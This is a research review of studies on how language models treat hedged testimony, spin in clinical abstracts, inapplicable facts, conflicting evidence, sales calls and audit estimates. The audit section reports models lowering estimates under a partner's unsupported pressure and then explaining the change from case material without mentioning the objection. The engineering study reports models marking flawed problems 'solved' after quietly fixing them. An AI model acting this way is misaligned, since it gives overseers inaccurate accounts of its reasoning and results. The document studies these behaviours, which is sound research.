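*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedged or confident wording sways LLM judges. The judges saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" without changing the substance. The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

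| Judge | Plain wording | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% |

Hedging also made GPT-4o less likely to accept wrong answers, but the drop was smaller, from 18% to 11%. The model became more sceptical and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (its d′, a measure of discrimination, fell from about 2.4 to 1.8). People who judged a sample of the answers were 87% accurate whichever wording they saw.

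The judges also compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. When only the right answer contained a hedge, Llama 3 8B chose it 47% of the time, down from 77% when both were plain. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Most judges preferred plain statements to confident ones, and confident ones to hedged ones.

A witness's hedge is evidence about whether the witness is right. A judge model should believe "I think it was him" less than "It was him" if nothing else settles the matter. In this experiment the reference answer settled the matter, yet some judges still marked the hedged answer wrong. A model might make the same mistake by discounting a nervous witness whose account security footage confirmed. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with witness statements.

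### What happens to caution in a summary

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* is the most detailed study of how summaries change the strength of claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten models (4,300 of scientific abstracts and 600 of full medical articles) and checked whether each drew a broader conclusion than its source.

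They counted three kinds of broadening. A summary might drop the limits on who a finding applied to, so that a result about the patients in a trial became a claim about patients in general. It might change the past tense to the present, turning "did not result in" into "does not increase". Or it might turn a finding into advice. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of these broader conclusions. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one.

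| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that overgeneralisation increased over the original abstracts by 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, depending on the prompt. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten models tested are far behind the best models of December 2026.

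Across the models that received it, the instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a general conclusion, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that the models didn't treat a change of tense or scope as an inaccuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend telling models to report results in the past tense, which would address that directly. Reducing the randomness of the output to zero cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76%.

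The human comparison used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not more general than the articles by a statistically significant margin. The odds that a summary contained a general conclusion were almost five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts. Journalists or press officers might have done worse than these experts, who were writing for other doctors.

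Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of claims, not the loss of hedges, and many of the broader conclusions still contained "may" or "suggests". Their standard is also strict, since it counts "surgery is associated with less cancer" as broader than "surgery was associated with less cancer". In testimony, though, such a change can matter a great deal. Changing "he had a knife that night" to "he carries a knife" turns a claim about one night into a claim about a habit.

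*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured how models change the certainty of claims when they paraphrase, simplify or summarise texts. The models generally raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The problem was worse for scientific texts than for medical reports, where certainty changed in 2% to 5% of cases. For three of the five models, increases in the medical reports were more than twice as common as decreases. An LLM judge compared whole documents, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. Even a low rate of such changes could matter in testimony, where a case may depend on one sentence.

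### Spoken hedges disappear first

Unlike scientists, witnesses usually hedge with phrases like "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel like", which a summariser can easily mistake for padding. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (September 2026), Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa measured what happened to such phrases in compressed transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Of these videos, 64 contained misinformation that could harm viewers, and ten were sound.

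When a small model, Qwen2 7B, summarised the transcripts, the rate of conversational hedges fell by roughly four-fifths, to about nine per thousand words. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became more common, but not by nearly enough to offset the loss. The summaries also contained fewer words expressing certainty, so they weren't simply more assertive. They read more like polished explanations, with a larger share of technical or institutional words.

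Another model, CALM3 22B, then judged whether each video was sound, using either the full transcript or one of three shortened versions:

| What the model read | Misleading videos it passed as sound, of 64 | Sound videos it called misleading, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |
| Passages retrieved by a search program | 14 | 3 |
| Sentences selected as medically relevant | 9 | 4 |

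Part of the change came from the model being more inclined to believe what it read, since it also accepted more of the sound videos when it read summaries. But it also seems to have become worse at telling sound videos from unsound ones, with d′ falling from about 1.9 to 0.8, although ten sound videos are too few for a precise estimate.

Wake and colleagues can't show that the missing hedges caused the errors, because the summaries also lost much else, including emotional language and references to time. The version made of selected sentences kept its hedges at about the same rate, but nine misleading videos still went undetected. In a check of eight videos, the selection missed 77% of the relevant sentences. Both models were small and old, and one researcher assigned all the labels. Even so, the results favour giving a model the full transcript when it fits.

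### From transcript to finding

Suppose an investigator is looking into whether a site manager bribed a building inspector. One model summarises an interview with a witness, and a second uses the summary to write a finding:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Transcript | "It was getting dark. I think it was him, the site manager. He had that sort of jacket, anyway." |
| Summary | "The witness identified the site manager as the man who handed over the envelope." |
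| Finding | "An eyewitness confirms that the site manager paid the inspector." |

The summary omits "I think", the poor light and the jacket that the witness was partly going by. The finding then presents the identification as confirmed and the envelope as a payment. A reviewer comparing the finding with the summary might question the payment, but would have no reason to question the identification.

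A better second model would not solve this, because a witness who said "It was definitely him, I've worked with him for years" could have produced the same summary. The investigator can't tell from the summary which witness they have. Suppose 85% of confident identifications and 45% of hesitant ones are right, which is close to the pattern in Greenspan and colleagues' larger datasets. If the file contains equal numbers of each and the summaries make them look alike, a reader can only say that each identification has a 65% chance of being right. A reader who takes every identification as firm will assume 85%, nearly double the true figure for the hesitant witnesses.

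*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similar process called "interpretive lock-in", in which a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous term and that reading becomes the default as people and programs reuse the output. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Hedges also disappeared from testimony long before language models. Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a 2011 study of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. In 161 cases, a witness had confidently identified the wrong person in court. Records of the first identification survived for 92 of these cases, and the witness had not been confident in any of them. The psychologist John Wixted takes this to mean that the witnesses' early doubts were justified. The cases are all known mistakes, so they can't show how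 often an early hedge signals an error, but they do show that a court can miss a witness's early doubts when it hears only the later version.

The obvious safeguard is to quote the witness's exact words beside every important claim in a summary and cite the place in the transcript. A conventional program can check that each quotation matches the transcript. A model could also list the hedged statements in the transcript and check whether the summary preserves each hedge, much as Fox and colleagues' judge listed facts before looking for them in a clinical note.

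Some evidence suggests that asking a model specific questions helps it judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 235B score texts on a list of questions and trained a small program to combine the scores. On judging whether news summaries were faithful to their articles, this method averaged 74.9% across eight languages, compared with 70.1% when the model simply gave a verdict. The figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how many lost hedges such a check would catch.

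### Honest doubt and convenient doubt

Keeping "I don't recall" doesn't reveal whether the speaker has forgotten. *Saying More Than They Know* points out that existing research on hedge detection does not separate performed hesitancy from genuine doubt. No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models can tell a strategic hedge from an honest one.

The eyewitness experiments can't fill this gap because their participants had nothing to gain by sounding unsure. A classifier trained on them learns what "I think it was him" usually means when people are trying to be accurate. It would probably classify the man protecting his brother as an honest, moderately confident witness. Labels for evasion don't help either, because they don't record whether a claim of ignorance is true.

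Researchers could test this by establishing what people remember before giving them a reason to hide it. Participants would watch a film of an event and take a private memory test that paid them for correct answers. Some would then learn that they would earn more by avoiding a damaging admission without saying anything provably false, and an interviewer would question everyone immediately. "I don't recall" would count as strategic if the participant had just answered the question correctly and confidently in private, and as honest if they had failed it.

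A model would read the interviews with and without information about the payments, and a false alarm would be flagging someone who really had forgotten. The researchers could also tell the model how long each participant had seen the relevant detail, since forgetting something shown for a minute is more suspicious than forgetting something glimpsed.

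## Recognising spin and still being swayed by it

Noticing that a text is misleading is a different skill from allowing for it while doing another task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, often endorsed a source even after questioning its impossible margin of error. Researchers test detection by asking a model whether a text has a particular fault. To test whether the model allows for the fault, they give it the same text for another purpose, such as rating a treatment, and measure how much the fault changes the result. Most people who ask a model to summarise evidence need it to allow for faults without being asked, because they don't know which faults to ask about.

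Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than its data support. Medical research is a good place to study it because its use there is well documented. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers choose a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. If that result isn't statistically significant, they can still write an abstract about a secondary outcome or a group of patients who did well. Boutron and colleagues found in 2010 that about 60% of abstracts for such trials contained spin.

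### The same trial with and without spin

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on pairs of abstracts from 30 cancer trials, none of which had found a significant benefit on its primary outcome. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and the other was a spin-free version of nearly the same length that Boutron and colleagues had written for a 2014 experiment with cancer specialists. Both called the treatment "treatment A" so that nobody could recognise it.

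One of the trials compared two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The typical patient's cancer took 5.4 months to progress on treatment A and 3.4 months on the alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.43). The original abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective", while the rewritten one concludes that it was "not more effective". The original also leaves out the death rates, which were 35.4% on treatment A and 33.5% on the alternative.

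Yun and colleagues gave the models a definition of spin and asked whether each abstract contained it. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97% and GPT-4o mini 85%, while the weakest models gave every abstract the same label. A more detailed prompt may help. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a list of the forms spin takes, and the model labelled 60 abstracts from the 2014 experiment with 95.8% accuracy.

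Perlis then ran the model on 663 abstracts from three leading psychiatry journals, and it flagged 44.6% of them for spin. If it made mistakes at the same rate as before, about 40% of the abstracts contained spin and nearly nine in ten flags were correct. Flags for spin can be far more reliable than accusations of lying because spin is common.

Yun and colleagues also asked the models, without mentioning spin, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average. In the 2014 experiment, it had raised the clinicians' and researchers' ratings by 0.71 points, less than it raised those of any of the 22 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identified almost all the spin when asked, but it still rated the treatment 2.5 points higher when the abstract contained spin.

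The specialists also rated the trials with spin 0.59 points lower for rigour, so the writing may have made some of them wary. The models generally marked these trials down less, if at all.

The gap between models and specialists may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The rewritten abstracts state that the treatment was no better, so models may have given them very low scores, and models may also use more of the scale than people do. The paired abstracts also don't report exactly the same results, which could justify a small difference in scores, but hardly one of 3.38 points when all the trials failed on their primary outcome.

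Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for a ten-year-old. Three models rated the treatment from these summaries alone, and spin in the original abstract raised their ratings by 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points, almost exactly as much as when they read the abstracts. In a summary of one leukaemia trial, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, and later that treatment A was "a good thing for survival". No patients or other lay readers rated the summaries, so it isn't clear how much the summaries would mislead people.

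### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three ways to make the models take spin into account. They told each model its own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contained spin, told it the correct answer, or had it judge whether there was spin and rate the treatment in the same reply. All three prompts defined spin and told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts that contained it. The table shows how many points spin added to the benefit rating.

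| Model | Original prompt | Told its own verdict | Told the correct answer | Decides, then rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.63 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.23 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.93 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 4.10 | 3.97 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B (medical) | 4.83 | 4.50 | 3.70 | 3.60 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 2.59 | 1.94 | 1.14 |

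Having the models decide whether an abstract contained spin and give their rating together worked better than telling them the correct answer, even though their decisions were often wrong. The benefit therefore can't come only from knowing whether spin is present, and thinking about spin immediately before the rating seems to matter too.

All the trials had failed, so a low rating was always roughly right, and the experiment can't show whether the same prompt would make a model underrate a treatment that works. In one example, GPT-4o mini lowered its rating of an abstract with spin from 7 to 4, but also lowered its rating of the honest version from 3 to 2.

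The prompts worked less well on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. Spin added 1.99 points under the original prompt and 1.05 when the prompt included the correct answer. Giving the models their own verdicts did not help, probably because those verdicts were only 60% accurate on this set. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the best models of December 2026.

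### Checking what a trial set out to measure

A reader can also ask whether the trial met its primary outcome instead of looking for spin. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models this question about 250 cancer trials. The best model, o1, was right 92% of the time when given only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when given the title and full abstract.

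From the conclusions alone, o1 judged ten failed trials successful, but it corrected this when given the full abstract. Six of the ten conclusions never mentioned the primary outcome, one stressed a subgroup, and one mixed up primary and secondary outcomes. The other two contained no spin, but they named the better treatment and o1 wrongly assumed it was the new one. Comparing a model's judgements with and without the rest of the abstract therefore gives editors a rough way to find questionable conclusions.

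This method fails if the authors have removed the primary outcome from the whole paper or replaced it with another. Both are forms of selective outcome reporting, which means choosing which outcomes to publish, or how prominently, based on how they turned out. Readers can often detect it because researchers register their planned outcomes in a public database before the trial. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate of discrepancies in primary outcomes was 31%. But *RegCheck* (2026), which describes a program for comparing registrations with papers, cites a survey in which only 34.3% of medical journals' reviewers had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years.

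Language models can do much of this checking cheaply. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, had models compare the original plans for 150 trials with the latest versions on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. The models described each outcome in a standard form, matched outcomes across the two versions, and looked for changes. They found 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared and 422 of the 431 that researchers had added. The cost per trial ranged from $0.13 with o3-mini to $1.80 with o1.

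Ying and colleagues compared registry entries with each other, not with journal articles, where authors describe outcomes more freely. They also point out that some changes improve a trial, so a changed outcome doesn't prove bias.

Matching is harder when the wording differs. A paper that reports "glycaemic control" may be reporting the planned measure of blood sugar, but one that reports only "pain" has dropped half of the planned outcome "pain severity and knee range of motion". In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested small open models on 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes. A majority vote of three models was 90% accurate. Its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 7% of the mismatched pairs and wrongly rejected 21% of the matching ones. When the researchers told the models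 to reject outcomes that were only partly reported, Llama 3 8B rejected two-thirds of the matching pairs.

None of these experiments measured whether a model that finds a missing outcome then trusts the trial less.

### One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether LLM judges act on conflicts in the evidence. In June 2026, four judges assessed 150 claims that the AVeriTeC dataset labels as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. They could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". The instructions explained when to use "conflicting", told the judges not to answer "refutes" in such cases, and gave three worked examples. The judges received all the evidence, so a poor search could not explain a one-sided verdict.

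| Judge | One-sided verdicts | One-sided verdicts with minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% |

To test whether the judges had detected the conflict, Xu gave each one the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, with no mention of verdicts. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both real support and refutation, and required a quoted passage for each. Xu trusted a judge's answers only if the judge found a conflict in at least 70% of the cases it had itself labelled "conflicting", and seldom found one in one-sided evidence.

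GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 passed this check. Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Sonnet in 28 of 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, Terra reported a conflict only 8% of the time and Sonnet 12%. The other two judges failed the check, so the test doesn't show whether they had recognised the conflicts.

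A judge might notice a conflict only because it is asked about it, so Xu ran another test in which each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its own list in view. Terra still gave one-sided verdicts on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence on the other side. The same was true of 23 of Sonnet's 33 one-sided verdicts, 27 of gpt-oss-120b's 58 and 13 of Mistral's 37.

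Making the list reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges. Terra's rate fell from 29% to 18%, but it wrongly answered "conflicting" on 20% of the claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9%. Only gpt-oss-120b improved clearly without making this error more often. Its rate of one-sided verdicts fell from 48% to 39%.

Some of the one-sided verdicts may have been reasonable, because a judge can see evidence on both sides and still think one side is much stronger. One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three older models answered "refutes", as many careful readers would.

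People also disagree about which claims should be labelled "conflicting". When two reviewers assessed 20 of the claims for Xu, one gave three of them that label and the other gave it to two different ones. Xu therefore reports the rates as disagreement with the dataset's labels, not as error rates. But the judges often did not follow their instructions to prefer "conflicting" whenever the evidence both supported and refuted the same part of a claim.

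### True facts about the wrong thing

Samuel Bronston was asked about his own Swiss bank accounts and answered truthfully about his company's. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle true statements that answer a different question. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The model reads only that the wage was $5.15 on 1 January 1998, then chooses from $4.25, $5.15, two other amounts and "insufficient information".

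The October 2026 study tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 questions, with reasoning switched off. Wang and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with no added text. On these, the inapplicable fact made the models switch to the wrong answer it suggested 29.3% of the time on average. The rate was 72.8% for OLMo 2 13B and between 16% and 26% for the others. Some of the correct answers given without added text were probably lucky guesses. On a smaller sample, the average fell from 27.7% to about 18% when they kept only questions that a model got right with the options in three different orders.

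In separate requests covering 200 of the questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of the inapplicable facts as inapplicable. They still gave the misleading answer 20.3% of the time when they recognised the problem, compared with 66.1% when they classed the fact as applicable. Excluding OLMo lowers the 20.3% to about 12%.

Supplying the right fact almost eliminated the problem. Given both the 1997 and the 1998 wage, for example, the models could identify the two facts as compatible and pick the one that answered the question. Across all the questions, the inapplicable fact misled them only 0.9% of the time when the right fact was also present. The right fact helped less when it was paired with a false statement about the right year, and the models still gave the false answer 21% of the time.

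A general warning was a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues told the models to use only applicable text, ignore their own knowledge, and abstain if the text did not settle the question. When the models had only the inapplicable fact, they gave the misleading answer half as often, but they usually abstained, as instructed, so their correct answers fell from 57% to 7%. Even when they had only the right fact, their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

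### Why recognition may not change the answer

One explanation is that models don't look for problems unless the task calls for doubt. This fits Yun and colleagues' results, since the models did better when the rating prompt mentioned spin. But the improved prompts added a definition, an instruction to be sceptical and information or a question about spin together, so we can't tell which of these helped. Xu's comparison is cleaner because only the instructions changed. Fuller instructions greatly reduced one-sided verdicts, but at least a fifth of the verdicts on conflicting claims were still one-sided, so a lack of instructions can't be the whole explanation.

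Another possibility is that models detect a problem and judge the evidence in separate computations, and the first doesn't always affect the second. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. Models rated a source's reliability before deciding how far to change their answer, yet the correlation between their ratings and the changes was only 0.46. *CausalT5k* (2026) found a similar gap in causal reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw in 91% of the arguments, but in about half of all cases it named the flaw and then gave an answer that didn't reflect it.

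Detection and judgment may be separate, and some models connect them much better than others. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable of two sources at least 99.5% of the time. Swapping the sources' track records changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by 100 percentage points but did not change Qwen's.

Asking a model about a flaw in a separate conversation can't prove that it noticed the flaw during the original task, because the question may direct its attention there. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), changing the wording of the prompt raised detection of missing steps in an argument from 31% to 79%, with the same rate of false alarms. Yun and colleagues' labels, Wang and colleagues' judgments of applicability and Xu's new conversations all have this weakness. Xu's lists are stronger evidence because the judge had them in view when it gave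 its verdict.

Researchers could also look for a trace of the spin in a model's internal activity while it rates a treatment. If there were no trace, the model probably never detected the spin, but if there were a clear trace and the rating still rose, the model would have detected the spin without correcting for it.

Detecting a problem also doesn't give a model the correct answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false assumptions in a set of questions but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, partly because it could not find the right answer. Wang and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty by counting only questions that the models could already answer.

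Models may also be swayed because they tend to avoid noncommittal answers. Xu cites an argument that training rewards confident guesses over admissions of uncertainty, but did not test the effect of training. The judges also gave one-sided verdicts on between 9% and 29% of the claims labelled as lacking enough evidence, which fits this tendency. The explanation works less well for *MisleadQA*, where the correct answer was as definite as the misleading one.

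*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that a required answer format can hide what a model has noticed. In October 2026, Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems made physically impossible. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12, but they pointed out the flaw every time, and in 11 of those cases they solved a corrected version and marked it "solved".

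These models had not been misled. An engineer who read the whole reply would learn about the flaw, but a program that read only the final status would not. Yang and Wang later retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to name and explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

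## Using models on company reports and audit explanations

Companies have more records to check than most witnesses do. They publish accounts, file reports with regulators and sometimes pay fines, and the promises in last year's report can be compared with this year's results. A model can therefore check a company's statements against these records instead of judging honesty from the wording.

This doesn't remove the problem of omission, because companies write many of the records themselves, and a fact may appear in none of them. Models can also have the right records and use them badly.

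### A sales call and a price list

Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, tested what a model gains from records in a simple commercial case, using 100 invented sales calls and the seller's price list and installation policy. The model had to decide whether each customer was worth pursuing and, if not, identify the obstacle. In 31 cases, the salesperson gave an assurance about budget or timing that the records contradicted. In one example, the customer has about $4,000 to spend and the salesperson says the order fits that budget, but nine units at $599.99 cost $5,399.91.

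Seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read the calls without the records in September 2026. They accepted the false assurance in 87% to 97% of the 31 cases. Balakavi concludes that the salesperson had persuaded them, but nobody could have known the order was over budget without a price list. A careful reader would have replied that the price needed checking, but the grading gave no credit for that answer. Only three of the 35 real problems came without an assurance, too few to show whether the models would have done better without one.

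Adding the records to the prompt made some models too quick to flag problems. GPT-4o found more of the real problems, but its share of fully correct answers fell from 53% to 20%. It correctly passed 15 of the 20 good customers when given only the call, but only six when it also had the records.

Results were better when the model extracted the products, quantities, budget and deadline, and a conventional program did the arithmetic. When GPT-5 did the arithmetic on the same extracted facts, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 81% for the program. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 76% and 80%, so stronger models may need less help. The method needs an exact written rule, and on another task, checking price quotes against company policy, no rule that Balakavi tried matched more than about 68% of the official answers. Balakavi works for a company that sells this kind of software.

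### An auditor's estimate under pressure

Much of what a company reports depends on judgement and can't simply be looked up. One example is the allowance for doubtful accounts, the amount a company sets aside for customers who may never pay. A lower allowance raises reported profit. Auditors form their own expectation of the figure, ask management to explain any large difference, and then look for evidence that supports the explanation. Under auditing standards, asking management is not enough by itself.

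In October 2026, Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had eight models play a senior associate at an audit firm whose client was an invented manufacturer. Some models ran at more than one level of reasoning, which made 12 settings in all. In one case, the client had recorded an allowance of $850,000 and the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The model read the figures, the team's expectation and management's explanation, and in half the trials it also read three supporting documents, such as a signed agreement. It then gave its own estimate, rated the risk of a serious error, and chose whether to accept the explanation, look for evidence, test the account further, or escalate the matter to a manager or partner.

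Wang placed each estimate on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the middle of the team's expected range. The average estimate in each of the 12 settings fell between 83 and 100 when the models saw only the explanation, and between 24 and 88 when they also saw the documents. The models therefore gave little weight to an unsupported explanation and usually much more to a documented one, broadly as the standards require.

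A follow-up message then told the model that somebody considered its estimate too high or too low, but gave no reason or new evidence. The objection came from the partner leading the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's finance chief. The table shows how many points the estimate moved on average, with one setting per model. Negative numbers are movements towards management's figure.

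| Model | Partner says "too high" | Partner says "too low" | Finance chief says "too high" | Finance chief says "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | +14 | 0 | +3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 | +16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | −59 | +77 | +3 | +71 |
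| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | −41 | +33 | −6 | +9 |

For the $850,000 allowance, 20 points is $220,000. Qwen's figures are less reliable than the others because its estimates moved by 15 points on average when it was only asked to confirm or revise its work.

The finance chief has the clearest interest in a low estimate, and the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered theirs when asked to by the finance chief. In most settings, the reviewer from another firm changed the models' estimates at least as much as the colleague did. Wang infers that the models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one, rather than insiders from outsiders. If so, the models showed motivational vigilance in a more realistic setting than the earlier stories about credit cards.

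The partner has a financial interest, though, because the client pays the audit firm's fees. When the partner called Sonnet's estimate too high, Sonnet lowered it in 75% of trials, so a client who couldn't influence the model directly might influence it by persuading the partner.

Wang attributes Gemma's last figure to the model accepting cautious suggestions from anyone, but it could also reflect vigilance. A finance chief who asks for a larger allowance is arguing against the company's apparent interest, so a vigilant listener might well take the request seriously.

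When a model changed its estimate, it usually justified the new figure by citing the case material and rarely mentioned the partner who had objected. Someone who read only the final explanation would think the model had reached the partner's view independently.

### A hint about a job

Some messages also contained a career inducement. The partner mentioned that promotions were coming and the associate was the front runner, or the finance chief mentioned that the company would be hiring and had been impressed by the associate's work. For comparison, other messages contained an irrelevant remark of similar length, such as that a meeting had moved to Thursday.

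Compared with the irrelevant remarks, the inducements reduced the models' movement towards the challenger's view by 5.8 points on average. They also raised the rate of escalation by 41 percentage points and the rate at which models named a threat to independence by 59 points.

Auditors' professional code treats a job with a client as a threat to their independence. The models' explanations suggest that they identified the job hint as such a threat, which may explain their different responses to the two hints. Opus 5.5 called the job hint a threat in every trial and escalated 97% of them. It never called the promotion hint a threat and escalated only 19% of those trials. An explicit inducement may therefore lead a model to treat an ordinary disagreement as a case covered by a professional rule.

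Wang did not test this explanation, and some of the fall in yielding was unrelated to careers. The partner's plain objection moved Sonnet by 25 points on average. Adding the remark about the meeting reduced this to 10 points, and adding the promotion hint instead reduced it to 2. Both inducements also praised the associate's work, which may have made the models more confident in their estimates. Praise is a weaker explanation for the rise in escalation, because it gives a model no obvious reason to report the matter.

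### Explanations that leave something out

Several recent models can resist a finance chief who offers no evidence or hints at a job offer. But a finance chief who wanted to mislead an auditor would be more likely to give an accurate explanation that left something out. Wang's experiment provides little evidence on how models handle such omissions, because management's explanation always fitted the figures. The cases also had no correct estimate, so the results show how far the models changed their estimates but not whether they were right.

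Models may be too easily swayed by supporting documents. GPT-6 Astra's average estimate fell from 100 to 30 when three documents supported management's explanation. That drop could be sensible if the documents included all the relevant evidence, but a serious mistake if management had supplied only those that helped its case.

A better test would leave out a fact that matters. Suppose management says it lowered the allowance because it has bought insurance against unpaid invoices, and supplies a signed summary of the policy. The summary doesn't mention that the policy excludes invoices more than 90 days late, and the accounts show that most of the client's overdue invoices are that late. Researchers could count how often a model asks for the full policy. To measure false alarms, they could count how often it makes the same request when the summary lists every exclusion.

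### Comparing green talk with action

Greenwashing means misleading people about environmental performance, often with vague or selective statements instead of false ones. It seems to be common. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) cites an Australian review of 247 businesses, 57% of which had made misleading environmental claims.

A survey of 61 studies found that software is good at identifying text about climate change but much worse at separating specific commitments from vague ones. Some studies look for selective disclosure by checking which subjects companies avoid. One found that companies say little about their climate strategy, measurements and targets. Another found that banks said little about the fossil-fuel industry despite investing heavily in it. Companies that had broken environmental rules published longer and more positive sustainability reports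 than those with clean records. A company may also avoid the subject entirely, a practice called greenhushing, which leaves a fact-checker with no claim to test.

Researchers have few labelled examples of greenwashing. Deciding whether a claim misleads may require expert knowledge and evidence from several documents, and publishing a list of offenders risks a defamation suit. Calamai and colleagues conclude that no dataset of verified greenwashing exists, so most studies measure signs that might indicate it. This can produce silly results, as when one scoring system gave a high greenwashing score to a tweet that only invited people to read about a company's commitment to a low-carbon future.

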